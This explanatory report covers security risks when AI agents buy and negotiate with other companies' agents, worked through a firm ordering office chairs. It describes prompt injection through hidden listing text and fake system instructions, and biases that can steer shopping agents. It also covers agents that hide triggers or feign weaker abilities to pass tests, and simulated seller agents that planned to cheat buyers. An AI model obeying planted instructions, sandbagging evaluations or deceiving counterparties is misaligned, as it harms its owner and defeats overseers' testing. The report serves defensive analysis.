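# Security risks when AI agents trade with other parties' agents

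## What happens when one party's agent deals with another's?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment card, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Many companies keep their agents inside their own systems, where the agents write code or sort documents. Others let agents buy goods, answer customers or bargain over prices, which brings the agents into contact with the websites, payment systems and agents of other people and companies. Most of the security problems in these dealings arise because whoever sends an agent can read its logs and change its instructions, but has no such access on the other side.

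### Terms

The word "agent" has no settled definition, as Anthropic (2026), a developer of language models, acknowledged in a submission to the US government's standards institute. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, offers a workable one. It counts a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop, planning a step, acting through one of its tools, observing the result, and repeating. The language model does the planning. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back, and can pause to ask a person for approval. The loop makes an agent useful for shopping, since it can try a second supplier when the first has no stock. But each step depends on the result of the previous one, and in a deal with another company, that company writes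 much of what the agent receives as results.

For example, a small firm might tell its agent to buy 40 office chairs and set a spending limit of $6,000. The firm is the agent's owner, which many sources call the "principal". The furniture supplier and its sales agent are together the counterparty. The agent's environment is all the data, tools, software, instructions and rules within which it acts. This includes the supplier's catalogue and order form as well as the firm's own budget file.

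The trust boundary is the line beyond which an owner can neither inspect nor change what happens. It is often closer to the owner than one would expect. Specialist suppliers now sell ready-made agents, as Reid and colleagues describe, and a firm can rent one even if it has no technical staff. The firm writes the instructions and reads whatever logs the vendor provides, but the model runs on someone else's machines.

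Cross-party harm is loss that one party's agent causes or passes on to someone else in the deal or to a third party outside it. The firm is harmed if the supplier's agent misdescribes the chairs, and the supplier is harmed if the firm's agent reserves stock and never pays. A third party, such as another customer, is harmed if the supplier's agent reveals that customer's private terms to win the sale.

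### Forty chairs in six steps

The purchase starts with discovery, when the firm's agent searches for suppliers, opens product pages and compares prices. The search provider decides which suppliers appear, and each supplier writes its own listing. For example, merchants send feeds of product data to ChatGPT, as OpenAI (2026) explained in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT*. The firm has a log of the pages its agent opened, but only the search provider knows what it left out. Suppliers also decide whether to let agents in. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform.

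The supplier lists the chair at $160, so 40 would cost $6,400, which is over the firm's $6,000 limit. The firm's agent then negotiates with the supplier's sales agent, and after several messages they agree on $142 a chair plus $240 for delivery, or $5,920 in all. Each company controls its own agent's instructions, including the firm's spending limit and the lowest price the supplier's agent may accept. Both companies keep a copy of the messages, but neither can read the other agent's instructions or the steps by which it reached an offer.

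A platform that hosts the conversation may hold a fuller record than either company. OpenAI lets some US businesses publish a "business agent" in ChatGPT, a separate chat that answers shoppers' questions on a brand's behalf. OpenAI builds the agent from the business's instructions and product feed, and keeps the transcripts. The business learns only the themes of the conversations, as Digiday reported in *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*, so it cannot read what its own agent told a customer.

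Commitment is the moment an offer becomes an order. The firm's agent fills in the supplier's order form, and the supplier's software turns the entry into an item code, a quantity and a set of terms. Suppose the two agents agreed on adjustable armrests but the item code stands for fixed ones. The firm's message log then conflicts with the supplier's order, even though both records are genuine. Some payment protocols are meant to reduce such mismatches by using a mandate, a signed, machine-readable record of what an owner has authorised.

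Payment brings in more organisations. With ChatGPT Wallet, for example, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so that neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real number. Banks and networks still evaluate each transaction, and the merchant keeps control of pricing, fulfilment and returns, according to The Paypers in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. A firm that paid for its chairs this way would have a record of its approval and a line on its card statement, but would not see the bank's risk assessment or the supplier's order system. Approval does not guarantee that an order exists.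 OpenAI cautions customers to check the retailer's own confirmation, according to Hindustan Times in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*.

The supplier and its carrier control delivery and hold the dispatch and tracking records. Neither agent can inspect the chairs, so the firm cannot check them against the deal until its staff open the boxes. In a card purchase, the charge has usually gone through by then.

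The chairs turn out to have fixed armrests, so the firm can ask the supplier to take them back or ask the bank that issued its card to reverse the charge. The supplier decides the first request under its returns policy, and the bank handles the second under the card network's rules. Both rely largely on what the two companies choose to submit. A court could order the supplier to disclose its agent's instructions and logs, but few small firms would sue over $5,920. According to Fortune (2026), Visa executive Jack Forestell described a related difficulty in which the buyer's intent and the merchant's processing may both be in order, yet "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". He said Visa was changing its token framework and the data it captures to prevent such cases.

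### Prompt injection and digital signatures

In the first three steps, the firm's agent reads text that the supplier wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection, where someone plants text so that an agent reading it will treat it as an instruction. A language model receives its owner's orders and a stranger's web page as one stream of text, with nothing that dependably marks which words carry authority. The supplier's specification sheet might contain a line in white type on a white background saying that the buyer has already approved the premium model. The owner never sees the line, and Anthropic has written of this indirect form of the attack that the agent has no reliable way to tell the planted text from legitimate content. An agent with a payment card that falls for the line places a bad order, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Attackers have more places to plant text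 when an agent uses more tools, and more chances to do so when a task has more steps. Negotiation makes filtering even harder because a bargaining agent has to let the other side's words influence it. For example, "We can do $142 if you order today" comes from a stranger but should change what the agent does next.

Digital signatures matter from the commitment step onwards. A signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares freely. Signing software combines the message with the private key to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message, and the check passes only if the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message. If someone changes $5,920 to $6,920 in a signed order, the check fails. Forging a new signature without the private key would take more computing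 power than any attacker has. A valid signature therefore shows which key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Someone trustworthy must separately vouch that the key belongs to a particular company. A valid signature also doesn't show that the message is true or the order wise. If a hidden line on a specification sheet has steered the firm's agent to the premium model, the agent's signature on that order is still valid.

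### Three tiers of governance

The firm's exposure depends on what rules it shares with the supplier. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents, which gives three tiers: singular governance, federated governance and open environments. The chair purchase can take place in any of them.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Suppose the firm belongs to a group that also has a furniture store with its own stock agent. The group can read both agents' logs, rewrite their instructions, test them together before the first order and stop either one at any time. If the stock agent reports 40 chairs when there are 30, the group can trace the error to its source and undo the transfer. The group's trust in the agents is based on knowing where both came from.

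Federated governance covers several organisations that deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The firm and an outside supplier might both join a purchasing platform with conditions of entry, a common messaging system and a procedure for disputes. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, lists a procurement agent negotiating with a supplier's fulfilment agent among the possible uses at this tier. The firm can no longer observe, correct or stop the other agent. It also faces, for the first time, an agent with an opposing interest, because a lower price for the firm means less revenue for the supplier. The firm can still complain to the platform's operator, which can hold records from both sides and exclude a member that breaks the rules. Its protection therefore depends largely on the platform's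 rules and the operator's willingness to enforce them.

In an open environment, the firm's agent finds a supplier on the public internet, with no central authority or mediator to oversee the deal. The firm may not know who operates the supplier's agent, or whether five competing quotes come from five companies or from one company posing as five (a Sybil attack). The sensible default is for the firm's agent to distrust other agents and check whatever it can. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes two ways to manage the risk. The owner can restrict the agent to a few permitted actions, or let it deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards. The second option needs registers of identity and reputation, which the department says are "not widely established".

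The tier depends on where the owner chooses to send the agent, not on the agent's technical ability. The same software that orders from the group's own store enters an open environment if somebody gives it a web browser and a card. Strong rules at one step of a transaction do not cover the other steps. When an agent pays an unknown supplier by card, the card network's rules bind the banks and the merchant on the charge, but they do not govern how the two agents bargained beforehand.

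### What is in use in late 2026

The large platforms most heavily promote an arrangement in which the buyer's agent uses an ordinary checkout on a website the seller built for people. OpenAI first tried to move the checkout into the chat with Instant Checkout, introduced in September 2025, which let US users buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said that the first version had not been flexible enough and that merchants could use their own checkouts while it concentrated on product discovery. TechInformed found that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners after the change.

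ChatGPT Wallet also has the agent take its payment token to the merchant's existing checkout. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the first release is limited to Pro subscribers in the US and requires a security check for every purchase. Spending limits that would let an agent buy unattended, like the chair firm's $6,000, are planned but not yet available. OpenAI asks merchants to set their firewalls to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots, but the fraud systems in front of the checkout may still refuse a legitimate purchase, as Help Net Security noted in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026).

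The card networks have published little about how many purchases agents make. Visa reported "hundreds" of agent-initiated transactions in controlled pilots by December 2025, according to its own announcement, quoted by Small Business Trends in *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. In November 2026 Visa opened its preparation programme to merchants and payment companies, with more than 140 participants, according to its release in Business News This Week, *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce*. The German version, *Visa erweitert Agentic Ready, um vertrauenswürdigen KI-gestützten Handel weltweit voranzubringen* (2026), adds more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets and says suppliers to other businesses can also join. These figures count companies that are preparing and don't measure how many purchases agents make. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael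 Miebach, told investors that the market was in its "early days" and that its numbers were not yet significant but were growing every week, as The Paypers reported in *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

Mark Zuckerberg said on Meta's third-quarter earnings call that more than 10 million people had started using Muse, the company's personal agent, since early September. He said that shopping was the most common use and that people spent an average of $200 per purchase. Engadget quoted him in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. The 10 million includes everyone who tried the agent for any purpose, not only people who bought something.

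Software was negotiating with human suppliers before agents began dealing with each other. In 2021, Walmart began using a chatbot from the company Pactum to negotiate issues such as payment terms with suppliers, with a person at the supplier typing the replies. That person can notice an odd proposal and phone the buyer, whereas in the chair purchase nobody reads the messages as the agents exchange them.

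It is hard to establish how often companies already put agents on both sides of a live order. Reid and colleagues asked people in marketplaces, insurance, finance and start-ups about their practice in mid-2026 (the acknowledgements name ten of them). They found that firms rarely connected even their own agents to one another by design, and that agents exposed to outsiders mostly did narrow jobs such as processing documents or answering routine queries. The sample is small and the market changes quickly. Still, if firms hesitate to link agents they fully control, they have more reason to hesitate over a stranger's. Sellers seem especially wary about price. PYMNTS reported in *Mastercard Expands Agentic Suite to Help Merchants Scale AI Shopping* (2026) that 46% of merchants in its survey named pricing and the final price as the functions they were least willing to let AI agents handle.

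Agents from different parties may interact without anyone having arranged it. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' own agents, built on open-ended systems such as OpenClaw, are starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer-facing services. A help-desk agent meant for people may already be dealing with customers' agents, under terms of service that the company wrote for human customers.

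## Why can an owner not know what its agent will meet?

The firm's agent deals with the furniture supplier only through the catalogue pages, chat messages, quote and order confirmation that the supplier sends. A supplier that intends to ship nothing can send the same text as one that intends to ship 40 good chairs. If it does, the agent will respond the same way to both, or with the same probabilities if the model picks its words partly at random. Better instructions don't solve this, because the agent can apply a rule such as "refuse dishonest suppliers" only to the messages it receives.

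Mahran (2026) proves a general version of this point in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. The proof sorts all possible inputs into classes, grouping together those the agent cannot tell apart, and assumes that the agent's output depends only on the input's class. The output, whether a verdict, a warning or a purchase, must therefore be the same for every input in a class. The honest and the dishonest supplier in the example belong to the same class.

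The dishonest supplier doesn't need to copy honest suppliers' messages perfectly. The total variation distance between two sources of messages is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. If this distance is 0.05 for honest and dishonest suppliers' messages, a rule that accepts 95% of honest suppliers must also accept at least 90% of dishonest ones. Language models make close copies easy to produce, and honest suppliers publish the catalogues that a cheat would copy. The firm's agent could ask for more evidence, such as photographs of the stock, but this helps only if a convincing answer takes the dishonest supplier more effort or money than the honest one.

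### The 9% threshold

Since the agent can't treat the two suppliers differently, it has to make the same decision for both. Suppose an honest deal leaves the firm $600 better off, while a dishonest one costs it the full $6,000 limit. If p is the chance that the supplier is dishonest, the firm's expected gain is 600(1 − p) − 6,000p. This is positive only when p is below 600/6,600, or about 9%, because one dishonest deal cancels the gains from ten honest ones.

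A bigger gain would raise the threshold, but the quoted price is only a claim, and a supplier that never means to ship can quote $100 a chair as easily as $142. Controls therefore have to reduce the loss, reduce the chance of dishonesty, or help the firm tell honest suppliers from dishonest ones. If the firm pays only a 20% deposit before delivery, it risks about $1,200, and the threshold rises to 600/1,800, or one in three. A platform that expels cheats lowers the chance of dishonesty.

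Suppose that one supplier in five is dishonest, and that at that rate the firm should buy from nobody. The firm then adds a check that every honest supplier passes but only a fifth of the dishonest ones can. Fewer than 5% of the suppliers that pass are dishonest, so buying from them makes sense again.

### Hidden quality

The share of bad suppliers can also grow because buyers can't identify them. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains this with used cars, and the same reasoning applies to chairs. Suppose half of all suppliers sell chairs worth $160 to a buyer that cost $130 to make, and the other half sell chairs worth $80 that cost $60. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $120. The good suppliers lose money at that price and leave. Buyers learn that only the bad chairs remain and pay no more than $80, although both sides would have gained from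 trading the good ones.

Mittal (2026) argues in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that agents' advertisements recreate these conditions. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common format for messages between agents, an agent publishes a card that lists its skills. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to outside tools, has similar descriptions. Both formats specify how to call a service, but neither has a field for how often it gives the right result. A reliable agent and one that exaggerates can therefore publish the same card, and the owner of the reliable one earns nothing extra. A card can be wrong even if its publisher is honest, because a language model can confidently misjudge its own competence. The argument is conceptual, with no new measurements. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) adds that the problem is worst for new agents, which have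 little public experience to set them apart, and expects them to get less work and so fewer chances to build a record.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated markets of this kind with agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Four sellers competed for four buyers who, like drivers at a garage, couldn't diagnose their own problems. Each seller learned whether a buyer's problem was big or small, then chose a cheap or an expensive repair and set a price. In one-off markets with no rules, sellers given no objective or told to maximise their own payoff always planned to do the cheap repair and charge the expensive price. Buyers stayed away, and trade collapsed.

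When the same agents played 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and nearly all the buyers entered the market. The self-interested sellers still planned to cheat almost every time. Buyers responded to low prices and ignored the profit margins, even though these would have shown them which repair earned the seller the most. One model version played every part in a simplified game, so the rates of cheating don't carry over to real markets. But the buyers' focus on price is worrying, because a quote is among the easiest things for a dishonest seller to fake.

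### What stays on the supplier's side

The firm cannot see the instructions, model or tools behind the supplier's messages. A2A secures the channel between two agents but verifies nothing about the agents themselves, as Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) point out in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a submission to the US government from the think tank Center for a New American Security. The firm can be confident that nobody altered a message on the way and still not know who built the agent that sent it.

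The supplier couldn't fully answer these questions either. Billions of learned parameters determine how its agent behaves, and the same input can produce different outputs on different days. According to Hayum and colleagues, neither defenders nor attackers can see exactly where such an agent's decisions will change. Reid and colleagues write that a company may promise fair dealing in good faith, and its agent may still arrive at a misleading bargaining tactic that nobody asked for. Honest disclosure by the supplier would therefore reduce the firm's uncertainty about the agent but not eliminate it.

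What the firm does learn can go out of date without warning. Mittal notes that a provider can swap the underlying model without changing its advertisement. Anthropic warns that a remotely hosted tool can be harmless when a customer approves it, but its operator can later make it return manipulated results, and the customer's agent has no way to tell. A tool installed on the customer's machine is safer in this respect because it stays at a version the customer can inspect.

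The supplier's agent may also pass parts of the job to stock and freight agents that the firm never deals with. Mittal calculates that three agents in a row, each right 85% of the time, produce a correct result only about 61% of the time. The calculation assumes that the agents err independently. Agents that share training data tend to fail on the same inputs, so the true figure could be higher, but this also makes a second agent a poor check on the first.

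A firm normally learns about its suppliers from experience, but here its own log records only that the armrests were wrong. The supplier's log might contain a mistyped item code, which would suggest an isolated slip, or an instruction to substitute the cheaper model when stock runs low, which would suggest that it will happen again. The firm can't read that log, so it can't tell which happened. Reid and colleagues add that companies' logs and monitoring aren't connected unless somebody builds shared infrastructure. The firm therefore can't learn much from how the same agent treated other buyers.

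Even a truthful message can mislead when the two sides use the same word differently. To the firm, "delivery by Friday" means the chairs are in the office by Friday, while the supplier's software may take it to mean the carrier collects them by Friday. A shared message format only partly helps. Reid and colleagues give the example of a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised", which two companies can fill in correctly but act on differently. Nobody notices the mismatch until the chairs fail to arrive.

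Counterparties also adapt to the firm's agent. A supplier's agent that finds a weakness in how the buyer's agent bargains can build its strategy around that weakness. It can also deal fairly on several small orders and then cheat on a large one, which Reid and colleagues call "last-mile betrayal". They also describe how the market as a whole can change more slowly. In their example, an agent passes its tests for booking reservations when a handful of other agents use the marketplace. Six months later it may compete with dozens for scarce slots, against strategies that didn't exist when its owner tested it.

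### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the firm runs its agent through 300 independent simulated purchases and none goes wrong. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence, the firm can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%. More generally, after n clean trials the failure rate may still be as high as about 3/n, because solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate r gives roughly (ln 20)/n, and ln 20 is about 3.

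A 1% failure rate may be tolerable when an agent buys office chairs, because it costs the firm an average of $60 per purchase against a gain of about $600. For systems that could cause severe harm, engineers typically look for failure probabilities of around one in a billion, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the ability to scheme. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate that low would take three billion trials without a failure.

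Independence matters too. If the 300 purchases involve only ten designs of supplier agent, with 30 runs each, and each design either always or never defeats the firm's agent, then the firm has in effect run only ten trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%.

The 1% bound also applies only to the mix of counterparties in the test. If the real mix differs from it by a total variation distance of 0.1, the failure rate can be up to 10 percentage points higher, raising the bound to about 11%. The worst case occurs when the extra tenth of real counterparties are all agents that the firm's agent always fails against. If a failure means losing the $6,000, 11% is above the 9% threshold, and 300 clean tests are not enough to show that the purchase is worth making. The firm can't measure the distance and correct for it, because that would require a fair sample of the counterparties it has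 yet to meet.

An attacker has no reason to behave like the average counterparty. A sequence of words that defeats the firm's agent might turn up in one ordinary conversation in 10,000, which would barely affect the average failure rate. But an attacker who finds it can open every attack with it. If the firm rents its agent from a vendor, the attacker may be able to rent the same one and practise on it in private.

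Tests can also miss behaviour that a counterparty's agent shows only under rare conditions. If a supplier's agent cheats only on large orders in the last week of a quarter, and one test in 1,000 recreates those conditions, a buyer who runs 300 tests has about a three-in-four chance of never seeing the cheating. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves lower bounds on the errors testers make in such cases when they can observe only inputs and outputs. A limit remains even if testers use earlier results to choose each new test. The bounds are more severe if a developer hides the trigger with cryptography, because a tester without the secret key has no feasible way to tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

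Tests are even weaker evidence that an agent lacks an ability. If a purchasing platform tests whether a supplier's agent can infer a buyer's spending limit from the buyer's counter-offers, one success proves that it can, but a thousand failures could mean either that it can't or that it is holding back. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* makes the same objection to DeepMind's tests for situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances), arguing that a pass shows only that the model did not act on such awareness on that occasion.

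Mahran explains why successes and failures differ in this way. An agent that draws finer distinctions than its examiner can ignore them and answer as a cruder agent would. A cruder agent can't imitate a finer one, because it gives the same answer to any two inputs it can't tell apart, and an examiner that tries both will notice. So no behavioural test can detect an exact imitation of a weaker agent. A sharper examiner can catch an imperfect imitation, and several examiners with different blind spots may do better than the best of them alone. The theorem shows only that concealment is possible, not that suppliers' agents practise it, though Mahran cites experiments in which researchers trained models to approximate a weaker model's pattern of abilities.

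*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* finds that testers can get around the limits of black-box testing if they have access to a model's internals. But the supplier's model runs outside the firm's trust boundary, so the firm would need the supplier's consent and a way to confirm that it was inspecting the model actually in use.

### What simulated counterparties add

A firm that can't test against real suppliers' agents can build imitations. Reid and colleagues suggest testing against a range of plausible counterparties, which could include other copies of the firm's own agent. They consider this less valid than joint testing with the real counterparties, because the results depend heavily on the tester's assumptions about how those agents work. For example, two copies of the firm's agent probably interpret "delivery by Friday" in the same way, so the test will miss the kind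 of misunderstanding that is likely with an unfamiliar agent.

Simulations are most useful when they find a failure. If an invented supplier talks the agent into a three-year service plan, the agent has a real weakness, even if the supplier was unrealistic. The firm can fix it and rerun the conversation after every update. People or agents playing a hostile supplier are especially valuable because they search for bad cases as an attacker would. If they find none, the agent may still have weaknesses that they missed.

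The firm can also test protections on its own side that don't depend on the counterparty. If ordinary payment software refuses any charge above $6,000, and nothing in the agent's messages can change that setting, engineers can check the code without predicting what suppliers will write. The check establishes the maximum loss, though it gives no assurance about the quality of the chairs.

### Instructions for cases nobody foresaw

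The economics of incomplete contracts deals with a related problem. People can't list everything that might happen during a deal, and writing down even the foreseeable cases takes time. Some terms are also useless because a court couldn't verify whether the parties had kept them. Real contracts therefore have gaps, and much of the outcome depends on who has the right to decide in cases the contract doesn't cover.

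An agent works under two incomplete contracts, the order with the supplier and the owner's instruction. An instruction to "buy 40 office chairs for up to $6,000" does not cover an offer of 38 chairs now and two next month, or a free service plan that renews at $900 a year. Economists call the relationship between owner and agent a principal–agent problem, in which someone relies on another party whose actions they can't fully observe and whose aims may differ from theirs. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the term to groups of AI agents.

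A human purchasing assistant would fill many of the gaps in their instructions with a sense of how the firm does business, and would worry about getting into trouble. According to Reid and colleagues, an AI agent has the company's standards only if someone supplies them, and it faces no real consequences for breaking them. The counterparty makes this harder because it can choose which unforeseen case to propose. The owner can keep the right to decide by telling the agent to refer back any term that the instructions don't cover. The owner then has to answer the agent's questions, which uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

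### How do people manage to trade with strangers?

Most of this argument also applies to a person buying chairs online. She sees a web page and some emails and can't know the supplier's intentions, but she usually gets her chairs. Online shopping shows that trade can work even when buyers know little about the other side.

But she doesn't rely only on her own judgement of the seller's messages. Akerlof ended his analysis with institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality, such as guarantees, brand names and professional licences. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) wrote that economists had since used such models to explain many institutions, especially different types of contract. Each institution changes part of the 9% calculation. A right to reverse a card payment cuts the buyer's loss. The threat of prosecution makes dishonesty less common, and a licence that cheats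 struggle to obtain helps buyers tell honest sellers from dishonest ones. Agents can get much of this protection by using a card at an established merchant.

These institutions developed around human buyers and sellers and may not suit agents as well, partly because agents can trade much faster. When customers arrive gradually, a bank that receives a few complaints about a fraudulent shop can cut it off before it has many more victims. Agents could place 1,000 orders like the firm's in an afternoon, worth $5.92 million in total, before anyone noticed that no chairs had come. Automated fraud checks would probably stop some of the payments, but banks and courts would settle disputes over the rest no faster than they do now.

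Agents are also more alike than people are. If 1,000 human buyers each have an independent 1% chance of falling for a trick, about ten will lose money, and rarely more than 20. Guarantees and insurance depend on losses being independent in this way. If the same 1,000 buyers use copies of one agent, a trick that works on one may work on all of them. The average loss across many such tricks could be the same, but an insurer that could easily cover ten claims might not survive 1,000 at once.

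Agents can easily get new identities, which weakens any punishment that depends on a name. A salesperson who cheats may lose a job and a reputation, while whoever runs a dishonest agent can start another under a new name. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could connect more than 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 people. According to Mittal, honest advertising is in a seller's interest when the seller would lose more by sustaining an exaggerated claim, including through later exposure, than it would gain by making the claim. A seller that can easily change its name avoids much of the loss from exposure.

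Simulations by Erlei and Meub give some evidence of how agents respond to familiar institutions. A liability rule brought every buyer into the one-off markets, as it tends to do among people. But the rule worked perfectly because the software prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved, whereas under real law sellers can still do so and may be penalised afterwards. Letting buyers verify which repair they had received produced no consistent benefit. Being able to recognise sellers from earlier rounds raised total income when sellers had no stated objective and lowered it when they were self-interested. Both measures had worked more reliably in an earlier experiment with human players.

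The comparison with human trade is therefore reassuring when an agent buys much as a person would. The chair firm keeps most of the usual protection if its agent pays an established supplier by card. But if the agent sends an irreversible bank transfer to a supplier that appeared last week, the firm has very little protection against what it doesn't know.

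## How can a counterparty turn an agent against its owner?

A dishonest supplier can deceive the firm's agent much as it would deceive a person, by making claims the agent can't check. It can also exploit the agent's own weaknesses, such as a tendency to accept the first offer or to follow instructions it finds in a web page. The supplier doesn't need access to the firm's systems, because the agent brings the supplier's listing, messages and perhaps software across the firm's trust boundary when it reads or runs them.

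### Listings written for agents

A supplier can first manipulate the firm's agent when the agent searches for chairs. Suppliers write their own titles and descriptions, and they can influence their ratings and place in the results. If the agent treats these as signs of quality, the firm may pay too much or get worse chairs. The firm probably won't notice, because it never looks at the options its agent passed over.

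*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock shop to measure what sways a shopping agent. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or office lamps, in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the positions, altered prices and ratings, and attached badges at random, so they could attribute changes in the agent's choices to changes on the page. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

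In the analysis, each product's score is the sum of contributions from its price, rating, position and badges. The agent's chance of choosing a product is e raised to that product's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to the score. This multiplies the odds of selection by about 2.9, which raises a 10% chance to 24.3%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the badge raises a 10% chance to 42.6%. A "Sponsored" label cut a 10% chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model.

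Claude Sonnet 4 was also about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias persisted when they received a plain ranked list of data instead of a web page.

A supplier can't normally award itself a platform's badge, but it can buy fake reviews. According to Allouah and colleagues, a rating 0.1 stars higher would let a seller charge about a third more without losing sales when the buying agent is Claude Sonnet 4, and 67% more when it is GPT-4.1. A supplier may therefore gain more by using fake reviews to raise its rating from 4.4 to 4.5 than by improving its chairs.

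The supplier can also use its own agent to tune the listing. In a further experiment, a second language model received data on how often the shopping agent bought each product. It was told to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but the most successful one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. If the descriptions were truthful, as instructed, a filter for lies or hidden commands would not have flagged them.

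The shoppers in these experiments had vague instructions to find a good product for a typical person. Specific instructions leave less for the model to decide. The newest models in the study almost never made mistakes when the instruction named a budget, a colour or a brand. For the chair firm, asking for "adjustable armrests" is safer than asking for "good value", provided that the listing describes the armrests truthfully.

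Newer evidence suggests that position has become less of a problem for agents that reason for longer. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and compared them with field data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank reduced a listing's chance of inspection by less. Position affected the agents' final choice mainly at lower settings of reasoning effort. Longer reasoning takes more computing time, so a cheap rented agent may be easier to steer. Wadi and Ma also suggest that a product's displayed attributes may now matter more than its placement. If so, a dishonest supplier would gain more by spending on reviews and descriptions than on rank.

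### The advantage of answering first

When the firm's agent asks several suppliers for quotes, the order of their replies can determine which supplier wins the sale. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, put agents on both sides of a market. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. The larger of the two markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A purchase had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements, and the customer's gain was that value minus the price.

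The customers' agents mostly bought from whoever answered first. The first of three proposals won 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, while the third rarely won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. It was smaller in the most balanced case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A supplier with nothing to deliver can easily exploit this bias because it doesn't need to check its stock before replying.

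When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents still contacted only a few businesses. An attacker might therefore harm buyers by flooding a search with irrelevant listings, without persuading them of anything.

These were 2025 models, and Wadi and Ma's findings concern the position of listings, so this evidence doesn't establish whether newer agents still rush to accept the first quote. Either way, the firm can avoid the problem by using ordinary software to hold all quotes until a deadline, shuffle them and give them to the agent together. This takes some time, and the firm loses any offers that expire before the deadline.

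### Instructions hidden in pages and messages

Prompt injection gives the supplier more direct control, because the agent may treat text the supplier has planted as an order from its owner. The agent may then buy the wrong chairs or, if it can open the firm's mailbox, send confidential files to the supplier.

Bansal and colleagues added manipulative text to businesses' descriptions to test whether agents would resist it. Some versions used familiar sales tricks, such as fake awards, invented reviews or scares about competitors. The two injection versions imitated system instructions. One told agents to choose the business regardless of other factors, and the other claimed there was an emergency and warned agents against the business's competitors.

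Claude Sonnet 4.5 was barely susceptible to any of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the emergency version had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business. The models differ so much that choosing one can matter more than the instructions the owner gives the agent.

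But resisting a handful of prepared texts is weak evidence that an agent can resist an attacker that keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Real attempts aren't fully independent. A model that resists one text often resists similar ones for the same reason, which lowers the chance, but an attacker can also learn from its failures, which raises it. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were allowed and whether the attacker could adapt between them.

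A supplier can make many attempts with little effort. It can vary its listings, send several messages in one negotiation or open new accounts. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey security research on agents that trade. They report recent work in which software automatically optimised injection texts using small amounts of data. They add that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how an attack worked. The firm might see only an unusual order.

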